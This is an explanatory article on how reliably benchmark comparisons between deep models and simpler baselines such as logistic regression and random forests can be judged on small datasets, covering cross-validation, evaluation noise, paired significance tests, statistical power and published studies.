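# Comparing deep learning models with simpler baselines on small benchmark datasets

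## What a benchmark comparison estimates, and how small the datasets are

Supervised machine learning uses examples with known answers to produce a rule that predicts the answers for new cases. A benchmark is a public dataset, or a collection of them, with an agreed way of scoring such rules. Deep models, which are neural networks with many layers, have long led the benchmarks built from images and text. On small datasets, meaning roughly 1,000 labelled examples or fewer, their lead over older, simpler methods is much less certain. The measured gap on these datasets depends heavily on which examples happen to be in the test set, how carefully each model's settings were chosen, and which datasets the organisers included.

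### A table of 300 patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 300 patients. Each row is a patient and each column a *feature*, such as age or blood pressure. A final column, the *label*, records whether the patient turned out to have heart disease, and the task is to predict the label from the features. This example is invented, but tables this small are common. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) teaches the subject using a heart-disease table of 270 patients and 13 features from OpenML, a public repository of datasets. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 18 datasets that are staples of university courses, and the smallest is a heart-disease table with 303 rows.

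A *learning algorithm* is the whole procedure that turns such a table into a predictor. A *trained predictor* is the fixed function that one run of the algorithm produces. It takes a new patient's features and returns a prediction. The algorithm typically looks for the predictor with the smallest errors on the patients in the table, and a flexible enough predictor can get those patients right by reproducing their quirks. Wright and colleagues give the extreme case of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, that grows until every endpoint holds a single patient. The tree predicts its own training data perfectly but may well fail on other patients, a problem called *overfitting*.

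So researchers hold some patients back. The simplest way is a *holdout*, in which they divide the table once, fit a model on one part (the training set) and score it on the other (the test set). *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) gives two thirds as the usual rule of thumb for the training set, which here means 200 patients for training and 100 for testing.

Most algorithms also have *hyperparameters*, settings fixed before training starts, such as the depth of a tree or the number of layers in a network. Choosing them by their test scores would tend to make those scores too optimistic. Researchers usually set aside some of the training patients as a *validation set* instead, and keep the settings that score best on it. That might leave 150 patients for fitting the model and 50 for choosing the settings.

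*k-fold cross-validation* gets more test cases from the same table. The researcher divides the 300 patients into k equal groups, or folds, fits a model on all but one, scores it on the fold left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. With five folds, each fit uses 240 patients and every patient is a test case once. For small datasets, Bischl and colleagues advise repeating the whole procedure with several new random divisions, called *repeated splits*, to average out chance differences between divisions.

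Cross-validation can be used for both scoring and tuning, but each needs its own splits. *Outer splits* give the reported score. *Inner splits*, made inside each outer training set, are used to choose the hyperparameters. *PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024), a benchmark of 44 small tables, tuned logistic regression this way with three outer and three inner folds. On the hospital's table, this scheme would set aside 100 patients as an outer test set and divide the other 200 into three folds. For each inner split, it would then fit each of four candidate settings on about 133 patients and compare them on the remaining 67.

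### Comparing predictors and comparing algorithms

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) distinguishes comparisons that seek the best trained predictor from those that seek the best learning algorithm. A company that makes an instrument for classifying blood cells wants the best predictor, because it collects labelled cells once, trains a predictor on them, and ships it in the instrument. A company whose email program learns to filter junk mail wants the best learning algorithm, because the program will train repeatedly on the messages its user flags.

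The hospital, if it means to install one particular predictor, is in the position of the instrument maker. A researcher who writes that some deep model beats boosted trees on small medical tables is in the position of the email company, since the claim concerns what the two procedures would do with other patients too. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, observe that the research literature studies learning algorithms, and they write out the quantity that a benchmark of them should estimate. In slightly simplified notation it is

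$$R_n(F)=\mathbb{E}_{D_n}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(F(D_n,\xi)(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here F is the learning algorithm, D_n is a training sample of n patients, and ξ is the random seed. F(D_n, ξ) is then one trained predictor, and F(D_n, ξ)(x) is its prediction for a patient with features x. The loss ℓ compares that prediction with the true label y. In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one.

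The innermost of the three averages is over every patient in the population the hospital's patients came from. It gives the predictor's true error rate, which nobody can observe directly. The middle average is over seeds. A neural network starts from random weights, so two runs on the same 200 patients produce different predictors, whereas ordinary logistic regression produces the same predictor every time and averaging over seeds doesn't change its error rate. The outermost average is over training samples, because another 200 patients from the same population would have produced a different predictor. A comparison of a deep model with a baseline estimates the gap R_n(F_deep) − R_n(F_base).

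A benchmark comparison applies to a particular training-set size. A model trained on 200 patients will usually do somewhat worse than one trained on all 300, so a holdout score usually underestimates how well a model trained on the full dataset would do. This would matter little for a comparison if both models lost equally, and Dietterich had to assume something close to this, namely that the difference between two algorithms changes slowly with the size of the training set. But in experiments on real images and reviews, Eve and colleagues found that the ranking could depend on the training size. Concluding from a win at 200 patients that the same model would win at 3,000 is therefore a guess.

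F also includes the hyperparameter search, the validation split and any early-stopping rule, which Eve and colleagues count as parts of the algorithm provided that they use only the training data. A comparison that includes logistic regression therefore has to specify how its settings are chosen.

Many benchmarks fix one training set and one test set so that all models are compared on the same data. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) points out that the real common basis for comparison is the population the data come from, and a single fixed pair of sets is only one sample from it. With plenty of data, a researcher could draw several separate training sets and a large test set, and so measure the averages in the formula almost directly. Dietterich noted in 1998 that many research datasets were too small for this, which is why the statistical tests in his paper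 are for comparing two algorithms on one small dataset.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that in ordinary linear regression, for a given set of features, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the predictor fitted to the whole table. Cross-validation estimates the average error of the predictors that the same procedure would produce from other samples. This average is close to R_n(F), so cross-validation is more useful to the researcher than to a hospital about to install one predictor.

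### The contenders

The *simple baselines* are established methods that need less computation. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression turns that sum into a probability of disease, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. A random forest grows many decision trees, each on a random resample of the patients and with only a random subset of the features available at each split, and combines their predictions. Single trees change a great deal when the training sample changes, so averaging many of them gives steadier predictions, and restricting the features makes the trees less alike. Boosted trees add small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations.

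The simplest deep model is the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which stacks layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between them. Larger networks for tabular data add shortcut connections between layers (ResNet) or attention, a mechanism also used in language models (FT-Transformer, SAINT). *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared most of these models in a test of three boosted-tree methods, 11 neural networks and five older baselines.

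One of the 11 networks, TabPFN, was an early *tabular foundation model*, a network pretrained on many tables. It takes the hospital's training rows and a new patient as input and returns a prediction, usually without retraining or tuning. The models in *Seldon TFM family* (2026) are a recent example. For images and text, the deep model is usually a large network that others have pretrained on general data and that the researcher fine-tunes (trains a little further) on the small dataset.

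### How small the benchmarks are

Eve and colleagues looked at the fifth of OpenML's datasets that people use most and found, as of November 2026, that more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples. They also collected well-cited benchmarks from fields where labels are expensive, among them these:

| Field | Benchmark | Examples | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical imaging (outlining organs and tumours) | MSD, 10 tasks | 30–750 | 2,260 |
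| Medical imaging (classification) | MedMNIST v2, smallest quarter of 18 datasets | 780–1,633 | 2,275 |
| Drug discovery | TDC ADMET, the nine sets under 1,000 molecules | 475–906 | 792 |
| Language: notes from doctor–patient talks | ACI-Bench | 207 | 237 |
| Language: biomedical questions | PubMedQA | 1,000 | 2,542 |
| Language: legal contracts | CUAD | 510 | 573 |
| Code generation | MBPP | 974 | 5,736 |
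| Tables | smallest quarter of a 111-dataset benchmark | 43–674 | 120 |

They picked these cases to illustrate a shortage, so the table cannot show what share of all benchmarks is small. It does show that the small ones are not obscure. The sizes count all the examples in use, so the test sets are smaller still.

Datasets are small partly because somebody qualified has to read each scan or contract. Knauer and colleagues add that clinical tables stay short because some conditions are rare and patients drop out before their follow-up. Short tables are common outside medicine too. GitTables, a collection of a million tables from the code-sharing site GitHub, averages 142 rows per table.

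Newer work still uses small datasets. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on a technique for data in which one class is rare. Half of the frequently used benchmarks whose sizes it lists have 800 examples or fewer. *When, Where, How* (2026), a paper on tabular foundation models, uses 20 OpenML datasets. Eleven of them have under 1,000 rows, and the smallest has 145.

Most of the curated suites on which researchers rank tabular models contain few small datasets. Knauer and colleagues counted the datasets with 500 examples or fewer in several suites. PMLB, a broad collection, had 158 out of 419, but the AutoML Benchmark had 2 out of 104, the TabZilla suite of McElfresh and colleagues had 4 out of 36, and OpenML-CC18, which requires at least 500 examples, had 1 out of 72. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated leaderboard, includes tables of 748, 768, 898, 907 and 1,000 rows.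 TabBench, the suite behind the Seldon models, runs from 500 to 150,000 rows, with a median of 3,996. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) gives a range of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 rows for many academic tabular benchmarks. A dataset the size of the hospital's, with 300 patients, is thus typical of applied work but rare on the leaderboards, so a model's leaderboard rank is weak evidence of how it would do on the hospital's data.

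### A noisy score and a badly fitted model

Small data does two separate kinds of damage. Take the holdout again, with 200 training and 100 test patients. The score on those 100 differs from the predictor's true error because they are only a sample. Another 100 would give another score while the predictor stayed exactly the same. This is *evaluation noise*. Separately, 200 patients may be too few to learn from, so that the predictor's true error is high and also shifts from one training sample or seed to the next. The shifting is *training instability*. Eve and colleagues divide the variance of a holdout score into these two parts. With g for the trained predictor and R(g) for its true error,

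$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}\mid g)\big]}_{\text{evaluation noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_g\big[R(g)\big]}_{\text{training instability}}$$

A larger test set shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone.

A single holdout score mixes two reasons a deep model might lose to a baseline. The 100 test patients may happen to be unusually hard for it, in which case the result is an accident of measurement and may reverse on the next split. Or the model may overfit the 200 training patients, in which case it is the worse algorithm at that sample size, and its high average error belongs in R_n(F).

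The two problems are also linked, because the training and test sets draw on the same patients. Moving some from the test set to the training set improves the predictor but makes its score noisier. Repeating the split reduces this noise, in some of the experiments by Eve and colleagues by as much as a test set about eleven times larger would, but each predictor still learns from only 200 patients.

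## How far accuracy moves by chance on a small test set

Evaluation noise is easier to calculate than training instability. For accuracy, the share of test patients a predictor gets right, it depends only on the true accuracy and the number of test patients. Five-fold cross-validation of the hospital's table puts 60 patients in each test fold, so 60 is a realistic starting number.

### One model's score

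Suppose a trained predictor has a true error rate of 20%, and so a true accuracy p of 80%. Each test patient then works like the toss of a biased coin. The outcome is 1 (right) with probability p and 0 (wrong) with probability 1 − p, and the variance of such an outcome is p(1 − p). If the n test patients are independent draws from the population, their variances add, and the average of n outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

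$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{60}}\approx 0.052$$

When a predictor with a true accuracy of 80% is tested on 60 patients, the standard error of its score is 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of such test sets would give a score within 1.96 standard errors, or 10 points, of the true accuracy, so the same predictor could score 70% on one set and 90% on another. Each patient accounts for 1.7 points, so a 5-point lead is a difference of three patients. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients.

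A researcher has to estimate which true accuracies could plausibly have produced a measured score. Putting the score into the standard error formula gives unreliable ranges on small test sets, especially when the score is high. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), on diagnosing autism from brain scans, considers a score of 95% on 60 test subjects, or 57 correct. The formula gives a range from 89.5% to an impossible 100.5%. The Wilson interval, which finds the true accuracies compatible with the score, runs from 86.3% to 98.3%. For 48 correct out of 60, it runs from 68% to 88%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models, shows that simple intervals for the difference between two models also miss the true value far too often when the test set is small.

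These calculations assume independent test cases. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes a scenario in which ten participants each contributed many data segments, and three of them supplied a large share. Counting every segment as a separate case gave an accuracy of 85.7% and an interval of 82.9% to 88.1%. Resampling whole participants widened the interval to between 67.7% and 91.6%, because the data came from only ten people.

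### Two models on the same patients

Suppose the hospital scores a deep model and a baseline on the same 60 patients, with these results:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep model right** | 41 | 7 |
| **Deep model wrong** | 4 | 8 |

The deep model gets 48 of the 60 patients right (80%) and the baseline 45 (75%), a gap of 5 points. If the hospital had used a separate set of 60 patients for each model, the variances of the two scores would add, and the standard error of the gap would be 7.6 points. With shared patients it is smaller, because both models tend to get the same difficult patients wrong, and those patients don't affect the gap.

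To see by how much, take the difference between the two outcomes for each patient. It is +1 if only the deep model is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of its square is d, the share of patients on whom exactly one model is right. Its mean is the gap δ, so its variance is d − δ². Here d is 11/60 and δ is 3/60, and the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.183-0.0025}{60}}\approx 0.055$$

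The gap of 5 points is thus smaller than its own standard error of 5.5 points.

McNemar's test uses only the 11 patients on whom the models disagree. If the two models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss, and the exact version of the test adds up the chances of a split at least as lopsided as 7 to 4 in either direction:

$$p=2\sum_{x=7}^{11}\binom{11}{x}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{11}=2\times\frac{330+165+55+11+1}{2048}\approx 0.55$$

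Two equally good models that disagreed on 11 patients would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time. For p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, the deep model would have to be right on 10 of those 11 patients, a 15-point gap in accuracy. A 9-to-2 split gives p = 0.065. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recounts that Dietterich preferred McNemar's test to one that treats the two accuracies as independent proportions.

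A quicker version approximates the p-value with the chi-squared distribution, but *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) advises against it when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, as there are here. The exact version, by contrast, tends to give p-values that are too large in small samples. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 7 against 4 it gives 0.39, so the conclusion doesn't change.

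The test compares two trained predictors, so a significant result doesn't account for variation between training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) estimates the effect of this variation in medical imaging. Even if accuracy varies by only 1 point between random seeds, a claim of superiority based on a 6-point gap on fewer than 300 test cases still has more than a 5% chance of being false.

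### How many test cases a 2-point gap needs

Failing to find a significant gap is weak evidence that two models are equal, because the test may have had little chance of finding one. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a gap that really exists, and researchers usually want at least 80%. For significance, the measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of test sets, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in all. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of test cases gives the formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to language-model leaderboards. For a true gap of 2 points between models that disagree on 10% of cases, it gives

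$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.10-0.0004)}{0.0004}\approx 1{,}950$$

This is more than six times the hospital's whole table. Without pairing, the number would be larger still: two models with accuracies of 80% and 78%, scored on separate test sets, would need about 6,500 cases each. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired calculation gave a median of 2.15 times as many cases as the paired one. Kotawala also warns that some common power calculators give the number of cases for two separate groups, and users may then apply a standard correction for pairing. With three of the five tools and formulas compared, this gives about half the number required.

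The number of test cases needed depends heavily on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on 20% of cases, it doubles to about 3,900. If they disagree on 2.5%, fewer than 500 are enough. The next table uses 10% disagreement throughout, and its last column is approximate because the formula assumes a normal distribution.

| Test cases | Standard error of an 80% accuracy | 95% range | Smallest true gap found with 80% power |
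|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.2 points | ±10.1 | none |
| 100 | 4.0 points | ±7.8 | 8.5 points |
| 300 | 2.3 points | ±4.5 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | ±1.8 | 2.0 points |

With 60 test cases, the models would disagree on only about six. The exact test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance. Even if the deep model were right in every disagreement, giving it a true lead of 10 points, the difference would be significant in only about 56% of test sets.

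Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated a true gap of 2 points with 10% disagreement. With 500 test cases, power was about 25%, and the significant results overstated the true gap by a factor of 1.9 on average, making it look like about 4 points. With 2,000 cases, power was nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1.

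Many published comparisons fall well short of such numbers. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 medical-imaging conference. In the classification papers, the best method led the next best by a median of 1 point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. Only 13% of these papers tested for statistical significance. For the 43 that gave enough detail, the researchers estimated the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as good as the winner. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the 43 papers and above 30% in 58%. The researchers didn't have the models' individual predictions, so they had to assume how often both models were right about the same image, but their conclusion held when they varied that assumption. They estimated that supporting a 1-point gain takes a test set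 at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images.

### Errors measured in simulations and brain-imaging data

The binomial formula describes the best case, in which patients are independent and the predictor is fixed. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) measured how far cross-validated accuracy differs from true accuracy in less ideal conditions.

The simulations used two overlapping clouds of points, set far enough apart for a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary) to be right 75% of the time. For each sample size, Varoquaux cross-validated the classifier on the sample, measured its accuracy on 10,000 new points, and repeated this 1,000 times. About 5% of the cross-validation estimates were too high by more than the amount listed in the table, and about 5% were too low by more than that.

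| Sample size | Each point held out in turn | 50 random splits, 20% held out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18.9 points | ±15.3 points |
| 100 | ±10.3 points | ±8.1 points |
| 300 | ±5.9 points | ±4.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 points | ±2.1 points |

For 100 samples the binomial formula gives ±7 points on the same scale, so most of the error is evaluation noise. Varoquaux confirmed this by replacing the trained classifier with the best possible one, built from knowledge of how the data were generated. This classifier had no training instability because it learned nothing from the sample, yet the errors were nearly the same. Error bars computed from the spread across folds, which many papers report, were much too narrow.

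Nobody knows the true accuracy in real brain-imaging data, so Varoquaux drew on earlier experiments that cross-validated on half of each dataset and compared the result with the accuracy on the other half. At the same 5% limits, the two accuracies differed by at least 10 points in either direction. Some of that difference is noise from the held-out half, which is itself only a sample. But scans from one person or session also resemble one another, which leaves fewer independent cases than the formula assumes. The median sample size in 642 brain-imaging studies was 89.

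Entrants in a Kaggle competition had to predict from brain scans which of 144 people had schizophrenia. They had 86 people for training, and the organisers scored each entry on a public test set of 30 people and a private one of 28. The two scores for the same entry differed by around ±15 points. Both scores are noisy, so the error in one is smaller than that. Varoquaux halves the difference to estimate it, but if the two errors are independent and about equal in size, the right divisor is √2, which gives about ±11 points. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, later looked at eight Kaggle medical-imaging competitions. In five of them, including this one, the difference between public and private scores varied by more than the winner's lead over the entry at the top-10% mark.

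### The best of several noisy scores

Noise distorts results more when researchers try several models and report only the best. Varoquaux showed this with brain recordings of one person looking at faces and at places, swapping the labels in every second session so that no method should predict them better than chance. Varoquaux then ran almost 50 ordinary analysis pipelines, which combined two kinds of classifier with different amounts of image smoothing and different numbers of brain locations. On all 12 sessions, accuracy ranged from 44% to 52%. The best pipeline reached 57% on six sessions and 71% on four. A researcher who had only four sessions and reported only the best pipeline would have claimed an effect that did not exist.

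Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% and a hospital scores them on the same 60 patients. Each score then has a standard error of 5.2 points. If the models' errors were independent, the best score would on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 88%, because 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. In practice the models share their patients, so an easy test set raises all ten scores together without changing which model wins. If any two models disagree on 10% of patients, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.10/60), or 4.1 points, and each model's share of that is 4.1/√2, or 2.9 points. A team that compares the best of ten versions of a deep model with a single equally accurate baseline should therefore expect to report a lead of 1.54 × 2.9, or 4.4 points, which would vanish on fresh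 patients. Choosing hyperparameters by their validation scores carries the same risk.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a company that submits many identical variants of a chatbot to a public leaderboard. Its formula multiplies the noise by √(2 ln N) for N variants, which gives an upper limit on the average gain from picking the best score. For 50 variants the limit is 17.7 leaderboard points, while the average gain is about 14.3 if the noise is normally distributed.

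Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much chance inflates the top model's score on 14 language-model benchmarks by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. The inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest estimates, 3.86 and 3.07 points, came from two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each. The researchers also ranked models on one half of the tasks and rescored them on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, as the square root in the standard error implies. The correction is less reliable, and can overshoot, when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

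### Why larger studies report lower accuracy

Publication can also favor lucky scores. When Varoquaux plotted the accuracies from several reviews of brain-imaging studies against sample size, the typical accuracy was lower in larger studies, although more training data should, if anything, raise it. Varoquaux proposes that this happens because journals mostly publish studies that find an effect, so a small study is more likely to be published if its score was lucky. Accuracy varies less by chance in large studies, so this selection inflates their scores less.

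Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, offer another explanation for the same pattern in schizophrenia research. Studies with few patients reached accuracies of 90% or more, but the best results fell below 70% once there were more than 150 people per group. They attribute this mainly to heterogeneity. A small study can recruit similar patients who live near one clinic and meet strict criteria, while a large one has to relax its criteria and recruit more widely, so it includes people whose brains are affected differently by the illness. In their model, if two groups of patients share only half of the brain features that distinguish them from healthy people, a classifier trained on one group loses about 16 percentage points of accuracy on the other. They also name publication bias as a possible cause.

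If a small study scored 90% because its patients were less varied, the score is real for that narrow group and should hold up on new patients recruited in the same way. If the 90% was luck, accuracy should fall even on those new patients.

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, removed the difference in recruitment by drawing random subsamples from one set of 1,868 people, half of them with depression. The classifier's accuracy on the full set was 61%. Cross-validated scores ranged from 10% to 95% in random samples of 20 people, and from 35% to 81% in samples of 100. When the researchers varied the training and test sizes separately, classifiers trained on 20 people and tested on 300 never scored above 69%. A single classifier trained on 1,254 people and tested on groups of 20 scored from 35%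 to 95%, and reached 70% or more in 30% of the groups. The scores of a dummy classifier that ignored the scans also spread more widely in small samples.

Small test sets can therefore produce very high accuracies without any difference between the patients. But the errors in these experiments went both ways, so noise alone wouldn't make small studies look better on average. For that to happen, low scores would also have to go unreported. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* provides evidence of this. Across earlier studies, accuracy fell as sample size rose, with correlations of −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first episodes of psychosis. The results were also spread asymmetrically around the average effect, as they would be if small studies with poor results had gone unpublished.

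So heterogeneity could also be a cause, though Varoquaux cites a study in which pooling scans from many sites improved the prediction of autism. The trend is less clear for deep models. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* found a correlation of −0.32 between sample size and accuracy across all its studies. The correlation was 0.02 for schizophrenia alone, so part of the overall trend may come from comparing different disorders.

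## What few training examples do to deep models

Even with a perfect test set, the hospital would have only 200 patients to train on, so its models could still be inaccurate or unstable. This has been a bigger problem for networks trained from scratch than for logistic regression or random forests. Since 2025, networks pretrained on millions of other tables have largely avoided it.

### Why 200 rows are too few for an ordinary network

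Suppose the hospital's table has 13 features. Logistic regression then has 14 numbers to fit, one weight per feature and a constant. An MLP with ten hidden layers of 100 units has

$$(13\times100+100)+9\times(100\times100+100)+(100+1)=92{,}401$$

That is about 460 parameters for every training patient, enough for the network to reproduce almost any set of labels, including wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed this by training standard image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted those labels easily, even when random noise replaced the pictures, and the usual penalties against overfitting made no real difference. So the hospital can't tell from a perfect score on the training patients whether the network has found a pattern or memorised the table. If 20 of the 200 diagnoses are wrong, a network trained until it fits every label will reproduce all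 20 mistakes and may repeat them on similar patients. Logistic regression, with only 14 parameters, can't memorise 20 individual mistakes, but it also misses any pattern that isn't a weighted sum of the inputs.

An image network compensates for having few training examples with a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Table columns have no such order, but each column usually means something by itself, as when blood pressure above some threshold signals danger. Decision trees build this in because each split compares one column with one threshold. An MLP's first layer starts with random mixtures of all 13 columns, and training has to separate them using 200 patients. Varoquaux considers this attention to single columns a very important assumption for a tabular model in *TabICL pretraining the best tabular learner*.

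Early stopping is also difficult with few examples. A network passes over its training data many times and tends to memorise it in the later passes. Practitioners therefore check the network on validation patients after each pass and keep the version with the lowest error. This takes 50 of the hospital's 200 patients away from training, and an accuracy of 80% measured on only 50 patients has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Some of this noise cancels because every version is tested on the same patients, but the researcher is still picking the best of many noisy scores. *TabArena* reported in 2025 that some deep models had overfitted their validation data.

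Boosted trees often use early stopping too, to decide how many trees to add. Random forests don't need it, and a test with very little data suggests that this helps them. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) gave each model only 16 labelled examples, split into four folds, so an early-stopped model trained on 12 and used the other four to decide when to stop. On 101 binary classification datasets, the two forest methods ranked ahead of every boosted-tree model and every MLP. On 119 regression datasets, one MLP ranked ahead of both forests, so early stopping can't be the whole explanation.

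### When one run misleads

In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the score from a single training run can stray from the average over many runs. They used Bayesian deep learning, which trains networks to give a range of plausible answers. For each of six datasets with a numerical target, they fixed a test set, drew 50 random training sets at each of nine sizes from 10 to 2,000 examples, and trained small MLPs on them. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which is better when a forecast places its probability close to the true value. Each run used a new training set and a new seed, so the spread in scores includes variation from both.

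One would expect the spread to shrink as the training set grows. It usually did for two of the four methods. For the other two, whose networks output both a prediction and its variance, it peaked at particular sizes on several real datasets. These are the worst points for the single-network version:

| Dataset | Training examples at the peak | Typical error of one run, relative to the 50-run average | Runs within 10% of the average |
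|---|---|---|---|
| Kin8nm (robot arm movements) | 500 | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Seoul Bike (bicycle rentals) | 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Tetouan (city power use) | 20 | 77.3% | about 0% |

A benchmark that trained this network once on 500 Kin8nm examples would thus report a score more than 10% off about six times out of seven. Zhan and colleagues also found that the variance of the score predicts the error of a single run almost perfectly, but this is nearly true by construction, because they measure the error as the standard deviation of the runs divided by their mean. Their finding about where the peaks fall is more informative.

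They trace the peaks partly to the training objective. For an example with true value y, predicted mean μ and predicted variance σ², the loss is

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Training can reduce this loss on a difficult example by moving μ towards y or by increasing σ². The gradient for μ is proportional to (y − μ)/σ², so it becomes small once σ² is large. The model can then keep treating the example as noisy and never fit it, and whether this happens may depend on the starting weights. A modified loss, which gives more weight to examples with a high σ², restored a steady decline on all three datasets in the table. On Kin8nm, ten restarts per run or four times as much training helped only partly.

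The peaks didn't appear on four classification datasets, so the hospital, whose task has a yes-or-no answer, has less reason to worry about them. But the experiment shows that a single run doesn't necessarily become more trustworthy as the training set grows.

Some training runs fail outright. With 200 training examples from a protein dataset, one of the steadier methods had a typical single-run error of 560%, because runs occasionally diverged. A fifth method, SWAG, averages snapshots of the network from late in training. On small training sets, it failed to collect enough snapshots so often that Zhan and colleagues left it out of the main analysis.

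### Large networks that generalised anyway

Deep networks with hundreds of weights per training example can still generalise on small tables, as Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) showed in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*. They trained the architecture counted above, ten layers of 100 units, on each of 116 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. The median dataset had 601 training cases and the smallest had 10. They tuned nothing, and without regularisation the networks usually fitted their training data perfectly.

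A random forest of 500 trees still beat the plain network on 72 of the 116 datasets and was 2.4 percentage points more accurate on average. With *dropout*, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step, the forest's lead fell to 1.5 points. The paper describes the networks as on par with the forest, which is a little generous because both leads were statistically significant. Results also varied widely between datasets. On monks-2, the network reached 90.3% and the forest 62.9%, which is worse than always guessing the more common class.

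Olson and colleagues explain the result by treating the network as a committee. Its output is a weighted sum over the 100 units of the last hidden layer, and one can split that sum into K parts:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)$$

They searched for ways to split a network into parts that each still classify every training example correctly, and often found them. If the parts make different mistakes on new cases, adding their outputs cancels some of the errors, much as averaging does in a random forest. They illustrated this with 400 simulated points in a square. One class contains every point inside a small circle and 15% of the points outside it. The circle covers 7% of the square, so no rule can exceed about 86% accuracy. The eight parts scored between 79% and 82%, the whole network 85% and a random forest 84%.

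One reviewer objected that the method requires the network and all its parts to reach 100% accuracy on the training data, which would work very badly on some datasets (NeurIPS reviews, 2018). On real data, Olson and colleagues applied the method only to datasets that had at least 500 examples and whose networks met that condition. Their evidence for the committee explanation therefore doesn't cover tables as small as the hospital's, although their accuracy results do.

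*When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests* (Xu, White and colleagues, 2021) compared forests and networks on tabular, image and audio data. Forests did better with small samples, even on images and audio, where networks overtook them once the samples were larger.

### Logistic regression on 44 small tables

These two studies used forests as the baseline, while Knauer and colleagues used logistic regression and compared it with four newer methods on their 44 tables of 32 to 500 rows. Two of the methods, AutoPrognosis and AutoGluon, search automatically over models and settings. The other two are pretrained networks, the first version of TabPFN and HyperFast, which generates the weights of a smaller network for each new table. They scored each method by its *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen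 patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

Logistic regression matched or beat the best of the four on 16% of the tables. It came within 1% of the best on 34%, within 2% on 48% and within 3% on 55%.

This result is not strong evidence in either direction. The best of four noisy scores is usually inflated by luck, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to logistic regression. But 3% is a wide margin, and a table of 100 to 500 rows is too small to show whether a gap of that size is real. The largest differences were on tables of 101 to 200 rows, where logistic regression reached an AUC of only 0.78.

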